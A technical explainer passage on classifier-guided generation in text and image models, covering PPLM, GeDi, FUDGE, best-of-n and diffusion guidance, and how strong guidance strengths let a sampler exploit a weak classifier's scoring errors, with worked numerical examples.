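# How a weak guidance classifier can steer a stronger generator into exploiting it

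## What it means to steer a generator with a classifier

Classifier steering, or classifier guidance, controls a generative model while it produces its output. The model, or generator, is a large neural network that produces text, images or molecular designs. A separate and usually much smaller network, the guidance classifier, estimates the probability that a finished or partial output has some attribute, such as a positive tone, an absence of insults, or a particular breed of dog in the picture. The steering procedure uses this estimate as a score and makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. The generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

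The method often works. But because the classifier only approximates the attribute, optimizing the score hard enough may produce outputs that score almost perfectly but lack the attribute.

Steering with a classifier is attractive mainly because it costs less than the alternatives. Retraining a large model for every attribute someone might want is expensive, and training one model to obey control codes means fixing the list of codes in advance. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) avoided both. They steered the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One kind of classifier was a single layer with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, which they described as 100,000 times smaller than the generator. Another was a list of words on a topic, which needed no training. A user can swap or combine classifiers, and setting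 the strength to zero restores the original model.

That factor of 100,000 somewhat overstates the inequality. The small layer takes GPT-2's internal representation of the text as input, so it uses much of what the large model has learned. A classifier can be weak in ways other than size. It may have been trained on little data, or it may be inaccurate on the outputs it has to score, and inaccuracy is the weakness that harms steering. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on film reviews and then used it on passages that opened with "The potato" or "The country". It still gave useful guidance, though its training didn't guarantee that it would.

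Researchers still use classifier guidance. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing text from a model's probabilities, treats it as one of two main families of guided decoding. In the survey, the classifier may be another pre-trained model, an outside service, or a reward model, a scorer that developers typically train on human preferences. The developers of the language model in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) controlled the sentiment and toxicity of its text by training only a lightweight classifier.

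### The steered distribution

Write p(x) for the probability that the generator produces output x, and p(a|x) for the classifier's estimate that x has attribute a. Steering aims to produce each output with probability

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)^w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every possible output and divides each value by the total. The exponent w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 the classifier has no effect. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and if both models were exact, it would give the generator's outputs that have the attribute, in their natural proportions.

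In practice, people set the strength well above 1. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. At a strength of 1, their classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but the pictures did not look like that class. Increasing the strength fixed this. A strength above 1 raises the classifier's probabilities to a power that widens the gaps between them, which concentrates the steering on outputs where the classifier is most confident.

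In work on reward models, the same formula usually appears with an exponential, p(x) · exp(w · r(x)), where r(x) is the reward. The two versions are identical when r(x) = log p(a|x). Among all distributions over outputs, the one this formula defines maximizes w times the average reward minus the KL divergence from the generator, which measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the original. So w sets how far the steered distribution can move from the generator for a given gain in reward.

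*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-answer example to show why a low guidance strength can have too little effect. A generator gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user's reward is 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one. At a strength of 1, the neutral answer rises only to 23%, because the generator's original probabilities still dominate. The obvious remedy is to increase the strength.

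Practical methods only approximate the formula. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one word-piece exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text.

The sampling procedure finds the classifier's errors, because it searches for high values of p(a|x) and a mistaken high value counts as much as a correct one. The generator has no aim of its own, and its weights stay fixed during steering. Terms such as "reward hacking", which suggest a model that has worked out how to please its judge, fit reinforcement learning somewhat better, because there the model's weights change in response to the score. The generator does limit which errors the search can reach: an output with p(x) = 0 stays at zero however large w becomes, and an improbable output needs a higher classifier score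 to compensate.

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the image work that the text version is named after, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) described this division of labour as a "product of experts", with each factor acting as a soft constraint. Each step of their procedure had a part that moved the picture towards what pictures in general look like, a part that raised the classifier's confidence, and a little random noise to keep the results varied. They observed that some earlier methods amounted to using only the classifier's part. Those methods produced unrecognizable images that the classifier scored highly.

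### Adversarial and fooling examples

Researchers have known about such errors since at least 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and used an optimizer to find a tiny change that would alter the label. They succeeded with every network and every sample they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. They called these pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs optimized to make a classifier mislabel them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the wrong label often comes with high confidence, and attributed the errors to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their input. The weakness remains after a decade of proposed defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small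 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents it as normal for convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition.

Random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier than optimized changes are. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Optimized changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The errors sit in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. An unsteered generator samples without regard to the classifier, so it will mostly miss these pockets, but a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a sample to raise the classifier's score can lead directly to one.

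Fooling examples are related but cruder. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images from noise or simple patterns instead of real pictures, keeping whichever mutant the classifier scored highest. The results looked like static or abstract wallpaper, yet classifiers labelled many of them as digits or familiar objects with over 99% confidence. One image classified as a starfish had little more than the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many images repeated a single motif, and the score often fell slightly when the researchers erased some of the copies, which suggests that the extra copies had raised the classifier's confidence.

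Their explanation was that a classifier learns only what separates one class from another. Its boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, including vast regions with no training data, and its score can be very high deep inside those regions. They suggested that a model of p(x) could help by marking such images as improbable, but generative models in 2014 were not good enough to test the idea. When a classifier steers a generator, the generator supplies p(x). This helps only while the generator has enough weight relative to the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues warned of steering by the classifier alone that "left unchecked it will quickly result in unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples".

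Researchers soon disagreed about whether ordinary image guidance already amounts to an attack on the classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without getting adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replied that following a classifier's gradient can be read as such an attack. They added that the usual measures of image quality also depend on a classifier, so good scores could not settle the question.

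### Three texts

The same classifier can improve a generator's output at one guidance strength and ruin it at another. Suppose, for example, that a generator can write only three texts and the user wants a positive film review.

- Text A is a fluent review by someone who liked the film. The generator gives it probability 0.20 and the classifier scores it 0.90.
- Text B is a fluent plot summary with no opinion in it. Its probability is 0.799 and its score 0.10.
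- Text C is the word "great" again and again. Its probability is 0.001 and its score 0.999.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following shares.

| Guidance strength w | A (positive review) | B (neutral summary) | C ("great great great") | Average classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 69% | 30.6% | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 98.6% | almost 0 | 1.4% | 0.90 |
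| 50 | 52% | almost 0 | 48% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.6% | almost 0 | 99.4% | 0.998 |

Moderate steering quickly removes B. B's score is a ninth of A's, so each extra unit of w divides B's odds relative to A by nine. C starts out 200 times rarer than A, and its score is only 11% higher, so each unit multiplies its odds relative to A by just 1.11. This compounds until the two texts are equally likely when w · ln(0.999/0.90) = ln(200), which is near w = 51. As w increases further, the output becomes almost entirely C, the text the classifier misjudges. The last column improves steadily throughout, even as the output shifts to C.

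The classifier in this example labels 99.9% of the generator's unsteered outputs correctly, if a score above 0.5 counts as "positive". Its one mistake is on a text that the generator almost never writes, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it.

If C were a thousand times rarer, the guidance strength at which it overtakes A would rise only from 51 to about 117, because that strength depends on the logarithm of C's probability under the generator. If the classifier instead scored A at 0.99 rather than 0.90, the strength would rise to about 585. If it scored C even slightly below A, C would not overtake A at any strength. Protection against C therefore depends mostly on how the classifier ranks the outputs it scores highest, where it often has the least training data.

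These values of w apply only to this three-text example. A real generator assigns probability to an enormous number of texts like C, and those probabilities add up, but a practical sampler may never find any of these texts.

### Exploitation, over-steering and loss of variety

When strong steering spoils the output, the classifier's errors are only one possible cause.

Exploitation means that the classifier's score rises while the attribute it should measure stays flat or declines. Khalaf and colleagues formalize this with a proxy score, which the procedure optimizes, and a true score, which the proxy stands in for. They define the "hacking threshold" as the strength beyond which the true score falls even though the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. If only A counts as a success in the toy case, the threshold lies near w = 4, where A's share peaks at about 99% and begins to decline,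 long before the decline becomes visible. Exploited output can also look normal. A dry sentence about the Great Barrier Reef might score as praise because of one word and still be fluent.

Over-steering means pushing the output so far from what the generator would be likely to produce that it degenerates. This can happen without a classifier. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) made models write in a different language by intervening directly on their internal activations. In all 20 combinations of model and direction, strong enough steering of the later layers caused some failure, often repetition or a collapse in the range of words the model would produce. A page of "great great great" could therefore mean that the classifier rewards repetition, or only that the steering disrupted the generator.

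The score helps to tell these apart. Wang and colleagues use "over-steering" only for degenerate output whose reward falls, and "reward hacking" for cases where the reward rises while a stronger judge rates the answers lower. This distinction is clearer than in most papers, though the two can occur together. For example, text C at w = 100 is both a classifier error and something the generator would hardly ever write.

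Loss of variety means the outputs become more alike, which can happen even when every output is good. At w = 10, the toy generator writes the same sincere, fluent review almost every time. Ho and Salimans illustrate the effect with three classes of points on a plane. As the guidance strength grows, each class moves away from the others and concentrates in a smaller area. Users may accept this deliberately, since Dhariwal and Nichol offered guidance as a way to trade variety for fidelity.

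Some of the loss comes from the sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, studied a bell-shaped distribution with a reward that falls with squared distance from a target point. In one setting the exact formula would keep a third of the original variance, while a common approximation keeps about 14% and overshoots the target. They call this reward hacking, although such a simple reward has no mislabelled region to exploit. Someone looking only at the samples could mistake this for exploitation, and would need a separate judgement of the attribute to tell the difference.

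## How the steering is done in text and images

The steered distribution describes whole outputs, but generators build their outputs in small steps. A language model adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an image model removes a little noise at a time. A practical method therefore has to either turn a judgement about the finished output into a correction at each step, or generate several finished outputs and choose among them.

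The methods differ in where they apply the classifier, what input they give it, and whether the sampler uses its gradient or only its score. The sampler can use the score to rank existing candidates, and the gradient also gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest. People use that direction to construct adversarial examples.

### PPLM: changing the generator's memory of the text

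A transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in each layer. It reuses these for each new token instead of reprocessing the whole text, and the earlier text affects the next prediction only through them. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model), a method by Dathathri and colleagues, steers the model by changing the stored keys and values while leaving the words already written unchanged.

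Call the store H and the change to it ΔH. For each new token, ΔH starts at zero, and the procedure repeats the following update 3 to 10 times:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH, and α is the step size, which acts as the guidance strength. The denominator is the length of the gradient raised to a power γ, which evens out the size of the steps. With γ = 1, every step would be equally long, however high the classifier's score already was. After the last update, the model recomputes its prediction from H + ΔH and samples the next token. Dathathri and colleagues usually set α to 0.01, but they doubled or tripled it for odd pairings, such as a text that opens with "The pizza" and has to be about the military.

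The classifier in PPLM takes GPT-2's internal vectors as input rather than text. For sentiment, it takes their average over the tokens so far and one token ahead. That next token hasn't been chosen yet, and a choice among separate tokens has no gradient, so PPLM uses a blend of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The classifier therefore scores internal states that may not correspond to any actual text, which leaves a good deal of room for the gradient to lead to high scores that no sentence would get.

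Replacing the classifier with a list of topic words makes the score even simpler. It is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log (p(word 1) + p(word 2) + … + p(word k))

The steering also made related words more likely, even though the score counts only the listed words. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". This happens because the correction acts on the model's internal state, where related words share features.

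PPLM has two restraints to prevent the unrealistic adversarial text that its developers warned of. The first is a KL term inside the update. Along with the classifier's gradient, each step follows a second gradient that keeps the altered model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones. Its weight is 0.01. The other restraint mixes the two sets of probabilities just before the draw:

p_final ∝ p_steered^g · p_unsteered^(1−g)

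Dathathri and colleagues found that values of g between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. At these values, mixing in the original model limits the steering only weakly. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the steered model gives it 50%. At g = 0.9, the token still has a weight of about 0.13 before rescaling, so mixing alone would not keep it out of the text.

### GeDi: classifying every possible next token

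PPLM needs access to the generator's internals and several forward and backward passes through it for each token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) needs only the generator's next-token probabilities. Its guidance classifier is a language model with 345 million parameters, which steers a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion.

They first fine-tuned the small model to write text that matches a label, such as "positive" or "negative". For any text, the model then gives one probability under the wanted label c and another under the opposite label c̄. Bayes' rule turns this pair into a classification:

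P(c | x₁…x_t) = P(c) · P(x₁…x_t | c) / [P(c) · P(x₁…x_t | c) + P(c̄) · P(x₁…x_t | c̄)]

This indirect method saves much computation. One pass of a language model gives probabilities for every next token, so two passes of the small model, one per label, are enough to classify all the candidates. An ordinary left-to-right classifier would need a separate pass for each candidate, and vocabularies typically hold 20,000 tokens or more. In Krause and colleagues' timings, the generator took 0.060 seconds per token unsteered, 0.095 seconds with GeDi, and 3.1 seconds with PPLM.

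Comparing two labels also cancels out whatever they share. A small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both "positive" and "negative", so the ratio stays near one and the word gets little boost. This is why a guide trained only on film reviews could set the tone of a story without turning it into a review.

The classification then multiplies the large model's probabilities:

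P_w(x_t | x_<t, c) ∝ P_LM(x_t | x_<t) · P(c | x_t, x_<t)^ω

Here x_<t is the text so far, and ω is the guidance strength, which Krause and colleagues set to 30 in all their experiments. At that strength, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gains a factor of 34 over a token with 0.8, and a factor of about 190,000 over one with 0.6. The effect is smaller in practice because the method divides the small model's log-probabilities by the length of the text, so a single token moves the class probability less as the text grows.

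A filter makes the steering more aggressive. It ranks all tokens by class probability and keeps them from the top down until they hold at least 20% of the steered probability. It also keeps every token whose class probability exceeds 0.8 and sets the probability of the rest to zero. The ranking depends only on the classifier, so the generator's probabilities affect only how far down the list the cutoff falls. The procedure then picks the most probable remaining token, with a penalty on words that have already appeared. Krause and colleagues found this penalty necessary to stop the text from degenerating.

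One of their early failures shows how a token-by-token classifier can distort a text. When they steered away from toxic language, some texts stopped mid-sentence. They explained that the guide could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic until it had ended, so the token that ends the text scored better than any continuation. The truncated texts may well have been non-toxic, so the classifier was not necessarily wrong about them. But its score did not measure whether a text was complete, and the generator's low probability for stopping there did not outweigh an exponent of 30. The researchers fixed this by hand, giving the guide a prior that favoured "non-toxic" and raising the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97 to compensate.

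### FUDGE: predicting how a partial text will turn out

A review that begins "I expected to hate this film" will probably be positive, but a classifier of the words so far might well call it negative. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained their classifier to predict the attribute of the finished text instead. The name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation. The method follows from applying Bayes' rule to one token:

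P(x_i | x₁…x_{i−1}, a) ∝ P(a | x₁…x_i) · P(x_i | x₁…x_{i−1})

The last factor comes from the generator. The factor before it is the probability that the completed text will have attribute a, given its first i tokens. To train a classifier to estimate this probability, Yang and Klein cut each labelled training text after its first token, after its second, and so on, and gave each resulting prefix the label of the full text.

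A generator steered this way can prepare for a word before writing it. In one test, the generator had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but the line would have been too short. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

At each step, the classifier scores the 200 tokens that the generator finds most likely. The procedure multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the generator's and rescales the results. No token outside this shortlist can appear, however high the classifier would have scored it, so the shortlist limits the classifier's influence as well as saving computation. The classifiers were small recurrent networks that took the text itself as input, and most were three layers deep and 300 units wide. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein trained them on ten million texts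 sampled from the generator, so these classifiers at least learned from the kind of text the generator writes without steering.

Yang and Klein also compared FUDGE with PPLM on the couplets. Given 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE completed 44% correctly by an automatic check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and PPLM completed none. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, so their gradients were no use for steering. Yang and Klein suspected that the last layer of GPT-2, which those classifiers take as input, doesn't hold this information in an accessible form. FUDGE's networks were also larger than PPLM's, so the comparison doesn't show whether the input or the size made the difference.

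With exact models, FUDGE's formula would give exactly the steered distribution at w = 1, because the classifier learns to estimate the sum over continuations that an exact draw requires. The match fails at other strengths. Take two openings:

- The first always leads to finished texts that score 0.5.
- The other leads half the time to texts that score 0.9 and half the time to texts that score 0.1.

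Both openings have an average score of 0.5, so at w = 1 they should get equal weight. At w = 10 the steered distribution favours the second opening by about 180 to 1, because 0.9^10 is so much larger than 0.5^10. A token-by-token method instead raises the classifier's average to the tenth power, which still treats the openings as equal. So turning up the method's strength makes it aim at a different distribution from the steered one. Yang and Klein noted that the classifier's output could be scaled, but they didn't scale it in the couplet task because doing so departs from Bayes' rule.

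Yang and Klein's baseline, a crude form of weighted decoding, doesn't look ahead. It adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list whenever that word could come next. They tuned the bonus on 60 short texts with a list of fantasy words. As the bonus increased from 4 to 32, their measure of how often the listed words appeared rose from 0.57 to 2.35, while the number of different words as a share of all words fell from 33% to 1%. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, fell from 35 to 7.5. Low perplexity usually counts as a sign of fluency, so the text scored better on this measure as it became more repetitive.

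### Reward-guided decoding and best-of-n

The method used in GeDi and FUDGE also works with other scorers. In reward-guided decoding, the scorer is typically a reward model, and the sampler multiplies the probability of each candidate token by exp(w · V), where V estimates the reward that the finished text will receive. The sampler uses only the value of V, so the reward model can be a black box.

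For exact steering, exp(w · V) has to equal the average of exp(w · r(x)) over all the ways the generator might finish the text. This is the same averaging problem as in FUDGE, and the right V changes with w. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solved it for image and biological-sequence generators by adapting an idea from work on language models. A small network predicts a histogram of the rewards a partial output may lead to, from which one can compute the correct average for any w without retraining. A shortcut for text is to apply a reward model trained on finished answers directly to unfinished ones, but these are unlike the inputs it was trained on.

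Best-of-n uses the classifier to score only complete texts. The generator writes n texts without steering, the classifier scores each one, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring text. This requires only the ability to draw more samples, without gradients or access to the generator's probabilities.

Best-of-n behaves differently from the steering formula, as the example with three texts shows. Text A was the sincere positive review, B was the neutral summary, and C was the word "great" repeated, which the generator produces with probability 0.001. With ten draws, best-of-n returns A about 88% of the time, B about 11% and C about 1%. C's share rises to 9.5% with 100 draws and to half with 693.

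Best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the draws, however small its lead in score. If the classifier scored C at 0.901 instead of 0.999, just above A's 0.90, best-of-n would return it equally often, but the steering formula would need a strength of nearly 4,800, rather than 51, to make C as common as A. If C were instead a thousand times rarer, best-of-n would need about a thousand times as many draws to return it half the time, whereas the formula would need only a little more than double the strength. So best-of-n protects better than the formula against classifier errors on outputs that the generator almost never produces, but worse against small ranking errors among outputs that it produces often.

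The same dependence on the generator limits best-of-n. Dathathri and colleagues found that ranking unsteered samples helped much less with topics than with sentiment. They thought ranking worked for sentiment because unsteered GPT-2 writes, say, negative sentences fairly often, so the candidates are likely to include one. They also combined the two approaches by generating several texts with PPLM's gradient steering and keeping the highest-scoring one. Before ranking, they discarded texts with too many repeated words and phrases, a filter that would remove a text like C.

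### Denoising and classifier guidance

To train an image diffusion model, developers mix a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε to give x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise level t rises. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step it uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, draws a sample from a Gaussian distribution centered on that image, and feeds the result back into the network. Dhariwal and Nichol trained with 1,000 noise levels and usually sampled in 250 steps.

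Classifier guidance moves the centre of that Gaussian. Let x_{t+1} be the current image and x_t the next, slightly cleaner one. Without guidance, the sampler draws x_t from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. To obtain a picture of class y, it should draw from

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) ∝ p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(y | x_t)

Sampling from this product exactly is impractical, but a good approximation follows in three lines. First, the logarithm of the Gaussian is

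log p(x_t | x_{t+1}) = −½ (x_t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_t − μ) + constant

Next, close to μ one can replace the classifier's log-probability with a straight line whose slope is g = ∇ log p(y | x_t), taken at x_t = μ:

log p(y | x_t) ≈ (x_t − μ)ᵀ g + constant

Adding the two and completing the square gives

−½ (x_t − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x_t − μ − Σg) + constant

This is the logarithm of another Gaussian with the same variance and with its mean moved by Σg. The guided sampler therefore draws

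x_t ~ N(μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t), Σ)

The factor s is the guidance strength. It acts as the exponent w, since s · ∇ log p equals ∇ log p^s. Σ multiplies the gradient, so the classifier has the most influence where the generator's prediction is least certain.

The straight-line approximation holds when the classifier's log-probability curves little within a single step, which is a reasonable assumption when the steps are small and numerous. A high guidance strength s can make the approximation inaccurate. Suppose that for one pixel Σ is 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1, and the slope is 3. At s = 1, the mean moves by 0.03, or about a third of a standard deviation. At s = 10, it moves by three standard deviations, to a value the generator would almost never have drawn, and the approximation may no longer hold there. The next denoising step pulls the image back towards what the generator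 has learned, and then the classifier displaces it again.

For sampling in 25 steps, Dhariwal and Nichol used a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Because this sampler has no Gaussian to shift, they instead subtracted √(1−ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t) from the network's noise prediction. For 256 by 256 pixel images, they chose a guidance strength of 1.0 with 250 steps and 2.5 with 25. A guidance strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sampler was used.

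The classifier has to work on noisy images because the derivation contains p(y | x_t), the probability of the class given the noisy image x_t. For most of the process, x_t looks like static, perhaps with a faint shape in it. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, so there is no reason to expect its gradient on static to point towards a dog. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the same kinds of noise used to train the generator, and gave it the noise level as an input. Such a classifier should spread its probability over many classes at high noise, and can concentrate it on fewer as the image clears. Ho and Salimans pointed out that this requirement generally rules out using a standard pretrained classifier.

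At 256 by 256 pixels, the classifier had 54 million parameters and the generator 554 million. The classifier was weaker in that it was a tenth of the size, but it learned from the same images and was built like the half of the generator's network that compresses the image. It was therefore a much stronger guide, relative to its generator, than the single layer in PPLM.

Even when a classifier is trained on noisy images, those images differ from the ones it scores during steering. It learns from noised versions of real photographs, or of unguided samples, but then scores images that its own gradient has already changed. Oertell and colleagues call this covariate shift. They calculate that, in the worst case, some guided images are exp(η · R) times as common during steering as they were in training, where η is the guidance strength and R is the range of the reward. If η · R is 10, that factor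 is about 22,000. A classifier can therefore be accurate on its training images but have been trained on almost none of the kind that steering produces.

Their remedy is to train on guided images in repeated rounds:

1. Run the guided sampler to a randomly chosen step and keep the half-finished image.
2. Let the generator finish that image without guidance.
3. Score the finished image with the reward function.
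4. Add the half-finished image and its score to the training data, retrain the classifier on everything collected so far, and start again.

Step 2 switches the guidance off because the classifier has to predict the average result of the generator's own completions. Oertell and colleagues prove that the procedure comes close to the correct steered distribution if the classifier's predictions stay accurate as the data grows. The procedure reduces the classifier's errors about the reward, but not errors in the reward function itself, which it takes as true.

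### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier. They trained one generator on labelled pictures and hid the label at random, in 10 to 50% of cases. The lower rates worked better. The network thus learned to predict noise both with the label, ε(x_t, y), and without it, ε(x_t). At each sampling step it makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

ε_guided = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, y) − w · ε(x_t)

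The rule can also be written as ε(x_t, y) + w · [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t)]. The term in brackets is the change that the label makes to the prediction, and guidance adds w times that change to the prediction made with the label.

Bayes' rule connects this to classifier guidance. The probability of a label given an image, p(y | x_t), is proportional to p(x_t | y) / p(x_t), so any generator that works with and without labels implies a classifier. GeDi uses the same idea to build a classifier from a small language model. If both noise predictions were exact, the bracket would be proportional to the gradient of the implied classifier's log-probability, and the rule would be equivalent to classifier guidance.

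Real networks are not exact, and their predictions need not be the gradient of any function. In that case, the sampler has no score to increase and no separate network whose mistakes it could find. Ho and Salimans objected to classifier guidance because it can be interpreted as a gradient-based attack on a classifier, and they conclude that the method cannot be interpreted this way.

That argument rules out one kind of failure, but strong guidance can still magnify the generator's own errors, which is called over-steering when a classifier does the steering. At w = 3, an error of 0.02 in the labelled prediction becomes an error of 0.08 in the result, unless the unlabelled prediction contains a similar error that cancels it. Ho and Salimans noticed oversaturated colours in their pictures at this strength. They also cautioned that a classifier derived from an imperfect generator is not guaranteed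 to be accurate.

The method runs the large generator twice per step, which can take more compute than one run plus a small classifier. It also requires a generator trained with the labels, so nobody can add a new attribute afterwards by training a small network. Guidance strengths from different papers must be converted before they are compared. Ho and Salimans apply a strength of w to a generator that already receives the label, which in theory is equivalent to applying w + 1 to one that does not.

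The table compares the methods by their access to the classifier, the computation each output requires, and how they keep the output close to what the generator would produce on its own. Only PPLM and classifier guidance follow the gradient of a separate classifier.

| Method | What the sampler uses | Number of queries | Size of the classifier relative to the generator | What holds the output near the generator |
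|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Gradient, through the generator's internal state | 3 to 10 updates per token | About 1,000 parameters against 345 million, but it reuses the generator's features | KL term with weight 0.01; mixing with 5 to 20% weight on the unsteered probabilities |
| GeDi | Scores for all next tokens | 2 passes of the small model per token | 345 million against 1.5 billion | Multiplication by the generator's probabilities, against an exponent of 30 |
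| FUDGE | Scores for a shortlist of tokens | 200 candidates per token | Small recurrent network against 345 million in the poetry and topic tasks | Multiplication by the generator's probabilities; only its top 200 tokens can appear |
| Reward-guided decoding | Scores for partial texts | One per candidate at each step | Varies; the reward model may be large | Multiplication by the generator's probabilities, against exp(w · V) |
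| Best-of-n | Scores for finished texts | n per output | Any | Every candidate is an unsteered output; n limits the search |
| Classifier guidance | Gradient, with respect to the noisy image | One per denoising step, usually 250 | 54 million against 554 million | Each step starts from the generator's mean and keeps its variance |
| Classifier-free guidance | Difference between two generator predictions | No classifier; 2 generator passes per step | No separate classifier | Both predictions come from the generator; w sets how far to go beyond them |

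## What theory says about when steering turns into exploitation

A classifier can score every output almost perfectly and still have useless gradients, so it matters whether a method follows the classifier's gradients or uses only its scores.

### Accurate scores with wrong gradients

Suppose a classifier's log-probability for the wanted class is exactly right everywhere, and we add a small, fast ripple to it, ε · sin(x/ε²), where x is the value of one pixel. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the log-probability changes by at most ε. The derivative of the ripple is (1/ε) · cos(x/ε²), so the slope changes by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the log-probability changes by at most 0.01, which would hardly affect the result of an accuracy test, but the slope changes by up to 100. In the earlier example of a pixel with variance 0.01, a slope of 3 shifted the pixel by 0.03. A slope of 100 would shift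 it by 1, which is ten standard deviations.

The construction comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, where the ripple can have any frequency. Raising the frequency can make the error in the slope arbitrarily large while the error in the scores stays fixed.

This ripple would barely affect a method that uses only scores. In the steering formula, the ripple multiplies each output's weight by a factor between e^(−wε) and e^(wε). After rescaling, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2wε), which is 1.22 at w = 10, but this bound does not apply to a gradient sampler.

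But the damage to a gradient sampler would probably look like over-steering rather than exploitation. With ε = 0.01, the ripple changes direction about every 0.0003 units, so the push at each step would be large and almost random. These pushes would ruin the picture without raising its score much, since climbing from the bottom of a ripple to the top gains only 0.02 in log-probability. Exploitation requires the score itself to be badly wrong somewhere, as it was for the text that repeated "great".

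Accuracy doesn't rule out such ripples, but the argument gives no reason to think that trained networks have them. Training on noisy images doesn't rule them out either, because the noise averages out a fast ripple almost entirely, so removing it would barely lower the training loss.

A related argument appears in work on image guidance, and it has a gap. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

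p(class i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + exp(f₂(x)) + …]

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change any probability. Logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 103 and 101. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a logit can be almost anything while the classifier's predictions and loss stay the same.

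Guidance uses the gradient of log p(y|x). The function g added in this proof cancels in the softmax, so log p(y|x) keeps the same values and the same gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about the training loss, which is −log p(y|x). Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, nevertheless use the proof to argue that ordinary training leaves a classifier's guidance gradients unconstrained, although they write a page earlier that guidance uses the gradient of log p(y|x). They give this argument as their reason for training a classifier with better gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the difference between logits and probabilities on the image classifier VGG19. After an alteration of this kind, heatmaps computed from the logits were badly distorted, while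 those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

So the proof applies to methods that follow the gradient of a raw logit, as some techniques for visualizing networks do, but not to classifier guidance. Kawar and colleagues' conclusion still holds, for a different reason. Adding the ripple to only one class's logit keeps it from canceling out. It then changes that class's log-probability by at most ε, but changes the slope of that log-probability by up to about (1 − p)/ε, where p is the class's probability.

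### Why high scores are overestimates

Errors in the score matter even without gradients, because picking high scorers also picks large errors. Let T be an output's true score and E the classifier's error, so that the classifier reports S = T + E. Suppose that T and E are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and that their standard deviations are 1 and τ. Among outputs that the classifier scores at s, the average true score is

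E[T | S = s] = s / (1 + τ²)

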